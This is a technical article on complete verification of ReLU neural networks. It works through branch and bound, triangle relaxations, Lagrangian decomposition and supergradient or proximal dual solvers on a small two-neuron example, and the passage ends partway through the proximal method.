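# Branch and Bound and Lagrangian Decomposition for Complete Neural Network Verification since 2020

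## What does complete verification ask, and how does branch and bound answer it?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given region. Testing runs the network on only a finite sample of inputs, so it can miss failures on the others. The best-known use of verification concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed enough to alter the network's answer but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have also verified small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

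Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Many complete verifiers handle networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, the function max(x, 0)) by branch and bound, an optimisation method from around 1960 that splits a problem into subproblems and discards each one that a fast calculation can settle. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on the field's regular contest, the best tools have converged on this design and run the fast calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Much of the progress since 2020 has been in these calculations.

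### The problem in canonical form

A verification problem consists of a network, a region C of allowed inputs, and a property that the outputs should have for every input in C. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, bring all such problems into one shape. They append layers to the network until it has a single output f(x), which is non-negative exactly where the property holds. The question is then about one number:

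is min f(x) over all x in C at least 0?

(Bunel and colleagues ask for a strictly positive minimum. The difference matters only when the minimum is exactly zero.)

If a network correctly classifies an image as the digit 7, C can be the set of images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. The network outputs ten scores, one per digit, and is robust on C if the score for 7 stays at least as high as the other nine. For a single rival digit j, one extra linear layer can compute f(x) = score₇(x) − score_j(x), which must be nonnegative on C. To cover all nine rivals, a verifier can solve nine separate problems or use the smallest of the nine differences as f. Since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), the result is still a ReLU network. Similar layers can express any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

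Some requirements cannot be expressed in this form. As Bollig points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), nobody can write a formula for when a picture shows a dog. Robustness avoids this difficulty because it compares the network's answer on an input only with its answers on nearby inputs.

With a hat for the value that enters a ReLU and no hat for the value that leaves it, the network in canonical form reads

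ẑₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁ zₖ + bₖ₊₁ and zₖ = max(ẑₖ, 0), with z₀ = x and f(x) = ẑₙ.

Here W and b are the weights and biases of each layer. Everything except the max is linear.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as verified does hold. An incomplete verifier usually means one that is sound but may fail to reach a verdict. It computes a lower bound on the true minimum. The property holds if this bound is non-negative, but a negative bound is inconclusive. Attack methods follow gradients to search for an input that violates the property, so they can refute a property but never prove one. A complete verifier must be able to do both.

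A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show every step:

f(x) = 1.25 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between −2 and 2.

Call ReLU(x) neuron 1 and ReLU(x − 1) neuron 2. The property to prove is f(x) ≥ 0. The graph is flat at 1.25 up to x = 0, falls to 0.25 at x = 1, and rises back to 1.25 at x = 2. The true minimum is therefore 0.25, and the property holds. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with hundreds of inputs, so a verifier has to prove such a property from bounds.

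### Intervals, triangles and a linear program

The cheapest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which pushes a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. A positive weight carries the low end of a range to the low end of the result, and a negative weight swaps the ends. For each hidden neuron this yields intermediate bounds l ≤ ẑ ≤ u on the input of its ReLU. Three cases follow:

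- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active on the whole region, and z = ẑ.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive, and z = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and its phase depends on the input.

Active and inactive ReLUs are linear, so they add no difficulty. In the example, neuron 1 has bounds [−2, 2] and neuron 2 has bounds [−3, 1], so both are unstable. Their outputs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The worst combination gives f ≥ 1.25 − 2 + 0 = −0.75, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic combines z₁ = 2, which requires x = 2, with z₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ 1.

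A better method keeps the link between a ReLU's input and its output. The graph of a ReLU between l and u is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, and z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation, also known as the Planet relaxation after the tool that Ehlers presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). The triangle has area ½·u·|l|, so tighter intermediate bounds shrink it quickly. It is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but it ignores dependencies between ReLUs in the same layer.

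If a verifier replaces every unstable ReLU by its triangle, only linear constraints remain, and minimising f becomes a linear program (LP), a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. For the example the program is:

minimise 1.25 − z₁ + 2z₂
subject to −2 ≤ x ≤ 2,
z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ x, z₁ ≤ (x + 2)/2,
z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ x − 1, z₂ ≤ (x + 2)/4.

Every run of the network satisfies these constraints, so the LP's minimum cannot exceed the true minimum. The LP reaches its minimum of −0.25 at x = 1, z₁ = 1.5, z₂ = 0. This bound is tighter than −0.75 but still negative. At x = 1, the real network has z₁ = 1, and the extra 0.5 in the LP solution is the gap between the top edge of the triangle and the ReLU below it.

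### Prices on constraints

Most methods developed since 2020 get a lower bound another way. They remove a constraint and add a penalty to the objective for violating it. The weight on this penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable.

The minimum of −x over −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, subject to the constraint x ≤ 0, is 0, at x = 0. We can drop the constraint and instead add λx to the objective, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The minimum of (λ − 1)x over the whole interval is then g(λ) = −2|λ − 1|. This is −2 at λ = 0, −1 at λ = 0.5, and 0 at λ = 1, but λ = 3 is too large and gives −4.

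All four numbers are valid lower bounds on the true answer. At any x that obeys the constraint, λx is zero or negative, so the new objective is no larger than the old one. Minimising it over a bigger set cannot raise the result. This property, called weak duality, means that every permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and a bad choice only makes the bound looser. The multiplier for an inequality is restricted to one sign, while the multiplier for an equality such as "these two copies of a variable must agree" can have either sign. For a linear program with a solution, the best multipliers recover the exact minimum, as λ = 1 does here.

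The practical benefit is that the search for good Lagrange multipliers can stop at any moment and still give a valid bound, called an anytime bound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to improve the multipliers step by step and take whatever bound it has when time runs out.

### Why the exact problem is hard

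In the running example, no choice of Lagrange multipliers can raise the bound above −0.25, because that is the exact minimum of the relaxed problem. Closing the gap requires handling the ReLUs exactly instead of relaxing them. An activation pattern assigns a phase, active or inactive, to every ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find its minimum. But N ReLUs allow up to 2ᴺ patterns, as Swisa and Katz note in *Learning to Split* (2025), which is too many to list for any network of useful size.

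A much better exact algorithm is unlikely to exist for the general case. In 2017 Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim but repaired flaws in the proof.

Their proof translates 3SAT into a network. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause just given, the expression

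ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

equals 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. This works only when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, whereas a network accepts every real number in between. Katz and colleagues had a component that they intended to accept only inputs within a small ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that it also accepts 2ε. Their replacement includes the sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is simply |x − ½|. Between 0 and 1 it reaches its largest value, ½, only at the two ends.

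Let y(x) be the sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all n variables, minus the clause expressions. A network with one hidden layer and one output can compute y. Within the region 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, y reaches n/2 exactly when x encodes a satisfying assignment. If each clause contains three different variables and the formula is unsatisfiable, y never exceeds n/2 − 1. So f(x) = n/2 − ½ − y(x) is non-negative on the whole region exactly when no satisfying assignment exists. This is a property in canonical form, so deciding such properties is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable.

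Sälzer and Lange's argument also shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right ReLU phases. Once the phases are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, and for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. The hardness result applies to the worst case. A particular network on a particular input region may have few unstable ReLUs, and a verifier may need to decide the phases of only some of them.

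### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound keeps a list of open subproblems, which at the start holds only the original problem. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on f over it.
2. If the bound is non-negative, discard the subproblem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
3. Otherwise run the real network on some input from the subproblem. If f is negative there, stop: the property is false, and this input proves it.
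4. If no counterexample turns up, choose an unstable ReLU and split the subproblem in two, adding the constraint ẑ ≥ 0 to one child and ẑ ≤ 0 to the other. Put both children on the list.
5. If the list is empty, stop: the property is true.

The subproblems form a tree, with the original problem at the root. The two children of a split together cover every input in their parent. Each child has one more constraint than its parent and one fewer ReLU to relax, so its relaxed minimum is at least as high as its parent's. The lowest bound among the current leaves is always a valid lower bound for the whole problem.

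A natural input to try in step 3 is the one from the LP's solution. In the running example the LP proposes x = 1 with a value of −0.25, but the real network gives f(1) = 0.25. Such a false alarm is a spurious counterexample, and it is what triggers the split. Splitting neuron 1 settles the matter:

| Subproblem | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Interval bound | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | unstable | unstable | −0.75 | −0.25 |
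| Child with x ≤ 0 | inactive | inactive | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Child with x ≥ 0 | active | unstable | −0.75 | 0.25 |

The triangle bound is non-negative in both children, so the verifier discards them and the proof is complete. Neuron 2 remains unstable in one child, but the verifier doesn't have to split on it, which saves work over listing all activation patterns. In this small network, the split constraint on neuron 1 happens to limit the input directly. In a larger network, a split constraint usually cuts the input region along a slanted plane or, for deeper neurons, a bent surface.

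The loop ends because every split removes one unstable ReLU, so a path through the tree can contain at most N splits. At the end of such a path every ReLU has a fixed phase, the relaxation has no triangles left, and the LP is exact. The verifier discards the subproblem if the LP's minimum is non-negative; otherwise, the minimiser is a real counterexample. The tree can have up to 2ᴺ leaves, so the loop may still take a long time to end.

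The argument requires two things of the bounding method, and fast methods can fail both. First, the bound must become exact once all phases are fixed. Interval arithmetic fails this even in the example. With x between 1 and 2, both neurons are active and f is x − 0.75, so its minimum is 0.25, yet separate ranges for z₁ and z₂ still give −0.75. Second, the method must detect combinations of splits that no input satisfies. Suppose a verifier makes neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, which requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. An LP solver detects the contradiction, and the verifier discards the subproblem. A method that sets the phases but ignores the split constraints would instead minimise 1.25 + 2(x − 1) over the full interval and return −4.75, with no ReLU left to split. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew attention to this problem in *Fast and Complete*. Earlier work had usually taken completeness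 for granted, but they showed that sound bounds and exhaustive splitting do not guarantee it without a check for contradictory splits.

A verifier can also split the input region, for instance by halving the range of one input. Input splits never create contradictory constraints. On aircraft networks with five inputs, Bunel and colleagues found little difference between simple versions of input splitting and ReLU splitting. For inputs with many dimensions, such as images, splitting ReLUs is far more efficient, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

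Papers use the label SAT in opposite senses. Verifiers with roots in satisfiability solving look for a violation, so they report a counterexample as SAT and a proof as UNSAT. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead uses SAT for a subproblem that satisfies the property.

### BaBSR, the starting point in 2020

Two tools from 2017, Reluplex and Planet, already split ReLUs into phases, although their papers described them in the language of satisfiability solving. Bunel and colleagues showed that both are special cases of branch and bound, which made it possible to compare them part by part. For example, Reluplex uses a looser relaxation than Planet, with the constant upper bound z ≤ u in place of the triangle's sloping edge. On the running example, this relaxation gives a bound of −0.75 at the root, no better than interval arithmetic.

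Bunel and colleagues used the comparison to build BaBSR, a verifier for convolutional image networks, whose journal version appeared in 2020. BaBSR always takes the open subproblem with the lowest bound and splits the ReLU that, by a quick estimate, would raise the bound most. It sets the split neuron's lower bound to 0 in one child and its upper bound to 0 in the other. It then updates the other intermediate bounds, taking the tighter of those from interval arithmetic and a fast method by Wong and Kolter that needs one backward pass through the network. It uses these bounds to build the triangle relaxation, a linear program that it solves with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Finally, it runs the real network on the solver's solution to check whether it is a true counterexample.

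The loose intermediate bounds were deliberate. Tighter bounds would shrink every triangle, but computing them with the solver takes two linear programs per hidden neuron, one for l and one for u. Bunel and colleagues did this on small networks, where it was worth the extra computation, but judged it infeasible on networks with large convolutional layers. There they accepted a bigger tree so that each subproblem would be faster to solve.

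Solving even one linear program per subproblem is slow. On a single processor core, it took 0.17 seconds for a network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds for one with 4,804, so an hour on the larger network allows fewer than 1,800 subproblems. GPUs helped little because linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Beta-CROWN* (2021). Standard solvers also often treat a convolution as a general linear operation and don't exploit its repeated structure. De Palma and colleagues kept the triangle relaxation but replaced the solver, computing the bound from dual variables with operations much like those of an ordinary pass through the network.

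## How does Lagrangian decomposition produce a bound?

The triangle relaxation of a deep network is one large linear program, but its constraints are local. Each ReLU's output depends only on its own input, and the inputs of one layer depend only on the outputs of the layer before. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) uses this structure to split the program into pieces that can each be minimized with a short formula, and links them with Lagrange multipliers. De Palma and colleagues extended the analysis in 2021 and built a complete verifier around it.

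### Cutting the network between layers

Lagrangian decomposition starts from the linear program described above, which minimises the output ẑₙ subject to the linear layers and the triangles. It then groups these constraints into blocks.

- Block 0 holds the input region and the first linear layer: x lies in C, and ẑ₁ = W₁x + b₁.
- Block k, for k from 1 to n − 1, holds the k-th layer of ReLUs and the linear layer that follows it: lₖ ≤ ẑₖ ≤ uₖ, the triangle constraints between ẑₖ and zₖ, and ẑₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁zₖ + bₖ₊₁.

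With this grouping, the ReLU outputs zₖ appear only inside block k. Neighbouring blocks share only the pre-activations ẑₖ, which block k − 1 produces and block k takes as input. The method therefore makes two copies of ẑₖ, ẑᴬₖ for block k − 1 and ẑᴮₖ for block k, and adds the constraint ẑᴬₖ = ẑᴮₖ. This adds variables to the program but doesn't change its minimum.

Next, the method drops the agreement constraints and charges for disagreement instead. Each hidden neuron gets one dual variable, and ρₖ collects those of layer k:

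q(ρ) = min [ ẑᴬₙ + Σₖ ρₖ·(ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ) ]

The sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1, and the minimum runs over all values that satisfy each block separately.

By weak duality, q(ρ) is a valid lower bound for every ρ, whatever the signs of its entries.

Without the agreement constraints, the blocks have no variable in common, and the minimum of the whole sum is the sum of the blocks' minima. If we set ρₙ = −1 so that the output fits the same pattern, then

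q(ρ) = min over block 0 of [ −ρ₁·ẑᴬ₁ ] + Σₖ min over block k of [ ρₖ·ẑᴮₖ − ρₖ₊₁·ẑᴬₖ₊₁ ].

### The minimum of each block

In block 0, we can substitute W₁x + b₁ for ẑᴬ₁, which leaves a linear function of the input, −(W₁ᵀρ₁)·x, plus a constant. If C is a box, as it is when each pixel may change by at most ε, we can choose each coordinate of x separately. The minimiser is a corner of the box, with each coordinate at its upper bound where the matching entry of W₁ᵀρ₁ is positive and at its lower bound where that entry is negative. If C is a ball, the minimiser lies on its surface, in the direction of W₁ᵀρ₁ from the centre.

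In block k, substituting the linear layer leaves a constant and one small problem per neuron:

minimise ρẑ − cz over the neuron's triangle.

Here ρ is the neuron's own dual variable, and c is its entry in Wₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁, which collects the prices of the next layer. A linear function on a triangle always has a minimum at a corner. An unstable ReLU has the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so its contribution is the smallest of three numbers:

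min{ ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u }.

For a stable ReLU the triangle shrinks to a line segment, and it is enough to compare the two ends.

Apart from these comparisons, evaluating q requires only multiplying by W and Wᵀ, so existing deep learning software can evaluate q for many subproblems at once on a GPU.

All three corners of the triangle lie on the graph of the real ReLU, so q(ρ) would be the same if the blocks contained exact ReLUs instead of triangles. For any ρ, the gap between q(ρ) and the true minimum therefore comes entirely from copies taking different values, not from relaxing the ReLUs within a block.

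### The example, price by price

The running example has one hidden layer, so it has only blocks 0 and 1. From here on, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the dual variables of neurons 1 and 2.

In block 0, the copies ẑᴬ equal x and x − 1, so the block's part of the objective is −ρ₁x − ρ₂(x − 1) = ρ₂ − (ρ₁ + ρ₂)x. Its minimum for x between −2 and 2 is ρ₂ − 2|ρ₁ + ρ₂|.

In block 1 the output weights are −1 and 2. Neuron 1 contributes the minimum of ρ₁ẑ − z over the corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). Neuron 2 contributes the minimum of ρ₂ẑ + 2z over (−3, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Together:

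q(ρ) = 1.25 + ρ₂ − 2|ρ₁ + ρ₂| + min{−2ρ₁, 0, 2ρ₁ − 2} + min{−3ρ₂, 0, ρ₂ + 2}.

| (ρ₁, ρ₂) | Block 0 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | q(ρ), including 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.75 |
| (½, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| (½, −½) | −½ | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1.75 |

When both multipliers are zero, there is no penalty for disagreement between the copies of a variable. Block 1 reaches its minimum at z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, the same impossible combination that made the interval bound loose, so the result is again −0.75. For any network, q equals the interval bound on the last layer when all multipliers are zero.

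The multipliers (½, −½) give a bound of −0.25, the exact minimum of the linear program. No other multipliers can give a higher bound, because the program's solution, x = 1 with z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 0, satisfies both blocks with copies that agree. The penalty at this solution is therefore zero for any multipliers, so the minimum can never exceed the solution's value of −0.25.

Even with the optimal multipliers, the copies differ. Neuron 1 has minima at both (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which require x = −2 or x = 2. Neuron 2 has its minimum at (0, 0), which requires x = 1. Neuron 1 can match x = 1 only by averaging its two corners, with weight 1/4 on (−2, 0) and 3/4 on (2, 2). This average is (1, 1.5), the spurious point where the linear program places neuron 1.

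### Bound propagation as a choice of prices

Faster, older methods would also find two of the bounds in the table. Bound propagation replaces each unstable ReLU with a single straight line and carries one linear inequality backwards from the output to the input. Its best-known form is CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018.

In the example, z₁ enters f with weight −1, so a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on z₁. The top edge of the triangle supplies one: z₁ ≤ (x + 2)/2. For z₂, whose weight is positive, any line z₂ ≥ a(x − 1) with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN uses slope 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and slope 0 otherwise. With bounds of −3 and 1 it uses 0, which gives

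f(x) ≥ 1.25 − (x + 2)/2 = 0.25 − x/2,

and the minimum over the input interval is −0.75, at x = 2.

The method by Wong and Kolter, which BaBSR used for its intermediate bounds, instead gives the lower line the same slope as the top edge, which is ¼ for neuron 2. The terms in x then cancel, leaving f(x) ≥ −0.25.

These inequalities correspond to the rows (½, 0) and (½, −½). In each case ρ is the coefficient of ẑ in the inequality with its sign reversed. For a deeper network, a single backward pass finds all the prices:

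1. Start at the last hidden layer with λ = −Wₙᵀ.
2. For each unstable neuron, set ρ = λu/(u − l) if λ is positive and ρ = aλ if it is negative. For an active neuron set ρ = λ, and for an inactive one set ρ = 0.
3. Multiply by the transposed weights to get the previous layer's λ, which is Wₖᵀρₖ, and repeat.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, had already described propagation as a greedy way of solving the dual of a relaxed problem. De Palma and colleagues proved that the values of ρ given above make q(ρ) exactly equal to the propagation bound. This can be checked for one unstable neuron using the corner formula, where c now equals λ. If λ is positive, the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) both give λul/(u − l), which is negative and is exactly the constant term that the top edge of the triangle adds to the propagated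 inequality. If λ is negative, both of these corners give values of zero or more, so the minimum is 0, which matches propagation because a lower line through the origin adds no constant term.

A solver for the decomposition can therefore start from a propagation bound and try to improve it. Wong and Kolter's multipliers happen to be optimal already for this small network. Neither their method nor CROWN is tighter on every problem, and De Palma and colleagues compute both sets of bounds and keep the tighter one for each layer. Deriving propagation from a dual is still common. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) obtains its backward rule this way, by eliminating the original variables, one layer at a time, from the optimality conditions of a linear program.

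### Fewer prices than Lagrangian relaxation

Decomposition was not the first dual method for the triangle relaxation that could stop at any time. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, applied ordinary Lagrangian relaxation to the exact problem. Two of them, Dvijotham and Kohli, later co-wrote the decomposition papers. They looked for an upper bound on the largest violation of a property. With the signs reversed to give a lower bound on f, their dual function is

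d(μ, λ) = min [ Wₙzₙ₋₁ + bₙ + Σₖ μₖ·(ẑₖ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σₖ λₖ·(zₖ − ReLU(ẑₖ)) ].

This version assigns Lagrange multipliers μ to every linear layer and separate multipliers λ to every ReLU. The only constraints left are the ranges of the individual variables: x in C, ẑₖ between lₖ and uₖ, and zₖ between ReLU(lₖ) and ReLU(uₖ). The objective can then be minimised over each hidden variable separately. The best value of each z is at one end of its range, and each ẑ requires a one-dimensional minimisation, which has a closed-form solution for ReLU and other common activation functions. Any choice of μ and λ gives a valid bound.

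It needs two Lagrange multipliers per hidden neuron, while the decomposition needs one. The smallest network on which Bunel and colleagues tested complete verification in 2020 has 3,172 ReLUs, so the decomposition needs 3,172 multipliers instead of 6,344.

For ReLU networks the two duals have the same best value. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that theirs is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's linear program, and the decomposition is another dual of the same program. The difference shows up before the optimum. In the example, take the best prices from the table, μ = (½, −½). The Lagrangian relaxation also needs a choice of λ:

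| Part of d(μ, λ) | λ = (0, 0) | λ = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and input | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ẑ for neuron 1, between −2 and 2 | −1 | −1 |
| ẑ for neuron 2, between −3 and 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| z for neuron 1, between 0 and 2 | −2 | 0 |
| z for neuron 2, between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −2.75 | −0.25 |

When λ is zero, nothing connects a neuron's input to its output. Neuron 1 takes the input −2 and the output 2 at the same time, which lowers the bound to −2.75. The decomposition gives −0.25 at the same μ because each of its blocks keeps the constraint between a ReLU's input and output.

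Bunel and colleagues proved in 2020 that this ordering always holds for ReLU networks: q(μ) ≥ d(μ, λ) for every μ and λ. The core of the proof concerns one neuron. With ρ = μ, the decomposition minimises μẑ − cz over corners that all satisfy z = ReLU(ẑ). Adding and subtracting λz changes nothing and splits the expression in two:

[ μẑ − λReLU(ẑ) ] + [ (λ − c)z ].

The decomposition must use the same corner in both brackets, whereas the Lagrangian relaxation minimises each bracket separately. A sum of separate minima cannot exceed the minimum of the sum, and summing this inequality over the neurons gives the theorem.

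The proof also shows that the two bounds are equal when λ = c, because the second bracket is then zero for every z and separating the brackets loses nothing. In the example, c is (1, −2), the negative of the output weights, so that choice of λ closes the gap. Therefore q(μ) is the best bound that the Lagrangian relaxation can reach at μ, and the decomposition gets it without searching for λ. De Palma and colleagues describe this as searching a smaller part of the dual space that is guaranteed to contain the optimum. They note that Salman and colleagues had written down the same restriction on λ but hadn't studied its effect on methods that improve a bound step by step.

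Bunel and colleagues tested how often the gap is greater than zero, which the theorem alone does not establish. They ran the Lagrangian relaxation on images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and then inserted the resulting μ into q. This made the bound strictly tighter for most images. Optimising q from the start gave an even tighter bound in the vast majority of cases.

### Where the idea comes from

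The technique is much older than neural network verification. Guignard and Kim (1987), in *Lagrangean decomposition for integer programming*, developed its theory for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. They credit earlier authors with the idea of copying variables. Glover and Mulvey used it for network problems in the 1970s, and others had since applied it to scheduling, shortest paths and assigning jobs. Guignard and Kim thought nobody had yet worked out what it implied for the quality of the bounds.

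Consider a maximisation problem with two sets of constraints, Ax ≤ b and Cx ≤ d, each manageable alone. Ordinary Lagrangian relaxation keeps one set and moves the other into the objective, weighted by Lagrange multipliers. Guignard and Kim keep both sets by imposing Cx ≤ d on the original variables and Ay ≤ b on a copy y, and move only the requirement y = x into the objective. The problem then splits into two subproblems, each with one of the original sets of constraints.

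The best bound from this decomposition is provably at least as strong as the best bound from ordinary Lagrangian relaxation. It equals the optimum over the intersection of two convex hulls, each the smallest convex set containing all feasible solutions of one part of the problem. If the two copies of the variables are equal for some choice of multipliers, that solution is optimal for the original problem.

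Decomposition does not always help, however. If one part has whole-number solutions even when they are not required, the bound is no better than the stronger of the two ordinary relaxations. Guignard and Kim show that when assigning jobs to agents with limited capacity, two forms of decomposition give the same bound as a simpler relaxation. They conclude that the extra computation would not be worthwhile in branch and bound for this problem.

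In neural network verification, both duals have the same best bound, which is that of the triangle relaxation. The decomposition gives a better bound when the Lagrange multipliers are not yet optimal. This matters because a branch-and-bound verifier usually stops long before they are optimal.

### The limit on every choice of prices

Guignard and Kim's description of the bound explains why no choice of ρ can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. Suppose the blocks contain the exact ReLUs. Within a block, the inputs of different neurons range over their intervals independently, so the block's convex hull consists of one triangle per unstable neuron, followed by the linear layer. The intersection of these hulls is the triangle relaxation. A block with two layers of ReLUs would have a tighter hull, but no simple formula gives its minimum.

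Salman and colleagues proved a broader version of this limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. No method that relaxes each nonlinear layer separately can give a tighter bound than the best convex relaxation of the individual layers, which for ReLUs is the triangle. These methods include bound propagation, the dual of the relaxed problem, and the dual that Dvijotham and colleagues took of the exact problem. The barrier applies for fixed intermediate bounds, since tighter ones shrink the triangles.

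They also measured how much the barrier matters, using more than 22 years of processor time to solve the relaxed problems exactly for networks that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they compared the largest perturbation that the relaxation could prove harmless with the smallest harmful one that an attack could find. The exact solutions proved only slightly larger perturbations harmless than Wong and Kolter's fast method did, and the attack's perturbations were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the exact solutions proved harmless. The true threshold lies in between, so part of the gap may be due to the attack, but optimal Lagrange multipliers would have closed little of it.

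A complete verifier can get past the barrier by splitting. In the decomposition, a split on a neuron simply removes one corner of its triangle. Suppose the verifier splits neuron 1 of the example and considers the child in which it is active. The corner (−2, 0) disappears, and the neuron now contributes min{0, 2ρ₁ − 2}. At the prices (1, −1), which gave −1.75 for the whole problem, the bound becomes

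1.25 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 0.25.

The bound of 0.25 proves the property for that child and is also the exact minimum. The calculation keeps the input interval at [−2, 2] and does not change the bounds of neuron 2. In the other child, where neuron 1 is inactive, the corner (2, 2) disappears instead, and setting the Lagrange multipliers to zero is enough to give a bound of 1.25.

The prices can also expose contradictory splits, such as neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active. The dual function for this subproblem is

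q(ρ) = 1.25 + ρ₂ − 2|ρ₁ + ρ₂| + min{−2ρ₁, 0} + min{0, ρ₂ + 2}.

At ρ = (−t, t) with t ≥ 0, the bound equals 1.25 + t, which grows without limit as t increases. A verifier using the decomposition can discard the subproblem once the bound is non-negative, as it already is at t = 0.

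## How is the dual problem solved, and how tight is the bound after a given time?

The best Lagrange multipliers ρ make q(ρ) equal to the minimum of the triangle relaxation, but a network with thousands of hidden neurons has thousands of multipliers, so finding good values requires an algorithm. Bunel and colleagues proposed two in their 2020 decomposition paper. The supergradient method is simple but needs a hand-picked schedule of step sizes. The proximal method requires more computation per iteration but sets some of its step sizes with a formula.

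### Following the disagreement

To evaluate q, the verifier finds the copies ẑᴬ and ẑᴮ that minimise each block's term of the objective. With those copies fixed, the objective is a linear function of the multipliers ρ, and its slope for each neuron is the difference ẑᴮ − ẑᴬ. This function equals q at the current multipliers and is at least as high as q everywhere else, because other copies may give a lower value there. The vector of slopes is therefore a supergradient of q. A small enough step along it moves the multipliers closer to their optimal values, even if the step lowers the bound.

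The supergradient method repeats this step:

1. Choose starting prices ρ.
2. Minimise each block at the current prices with the corner formula, and record ẑᴬ and ẑᴮ.
3. Replace ρ by ρ + α(ẑᴮ − ẑᴬ), where α is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return q(ρ).

In the running example, CROWN's Lagrange multipliers are (½, 0), which give a bound of −0.75. Block 0 has its minimum at x = 2, so ẑᴬ is (2, 1). In block 1, neuron 1 reaches its minimum at an input of either −2 or 2, and neuron 2 at either −3 or 0. If the verifier picks 2 and 0, the disagreement between the blocks is (2, 0) − (2, 1) = (0, −1). A step of size ½ in this direction changes the multipliers to (½, −½) and raises the bound to −0.25, the best this relaxation allows.

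The same step size can also worsen the bound. If the verifier picks −2 and −3 instead, the disagreement is (−4, −4), and the step leads to (−1.5, −2), where the bound is −12.75. The method may also step away from the optimal multipliers. Another step of ½ along (0, −1) would lower the bound from −0.25 to −1.75.

Supergradient methods usually take smaller steps over time. Bunel and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks that adapts each variable's step size to that variable's recent gradients. They lowered Adam's step size linearly from 0.001 to 0.0001 when using it inside branch and bound.

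### The proximal method

The supergradient method uses only the corners of the triangles, so its copies can keep jumping from one corner to another. In the example, the copies can agree only if neuron 1 is at (1, 1.5), which lies between two corners. The proximal method can reach such points.

It starts from a rule against large price changes. Instead of maximising q(ρ) directly, it maximises q(ρ) minus a penalty (η/2)‖ρ − ρᵗ‖², where ρᵗ holds the current prices and η sets the strength of the penalty. For fixed copies, the best new price is ρᵗ + (ẑᴮ − ẑᴬ)/η. Substituting this into the objective leaves a problem in the copies alone:

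minimise L = ẑᴬₙ + Σₖ ρₖ·(ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ) + Σₖ ‖ẑᴮₖ − ẑᴬₖ‖²/(2ηₖ).

L is the augmented Lagrangian, which has the same linear terms as q plus a penalty on squared disagreement. This penalty couples neighbouring blocks, so the corner formula no longer solves the whole problem at once.

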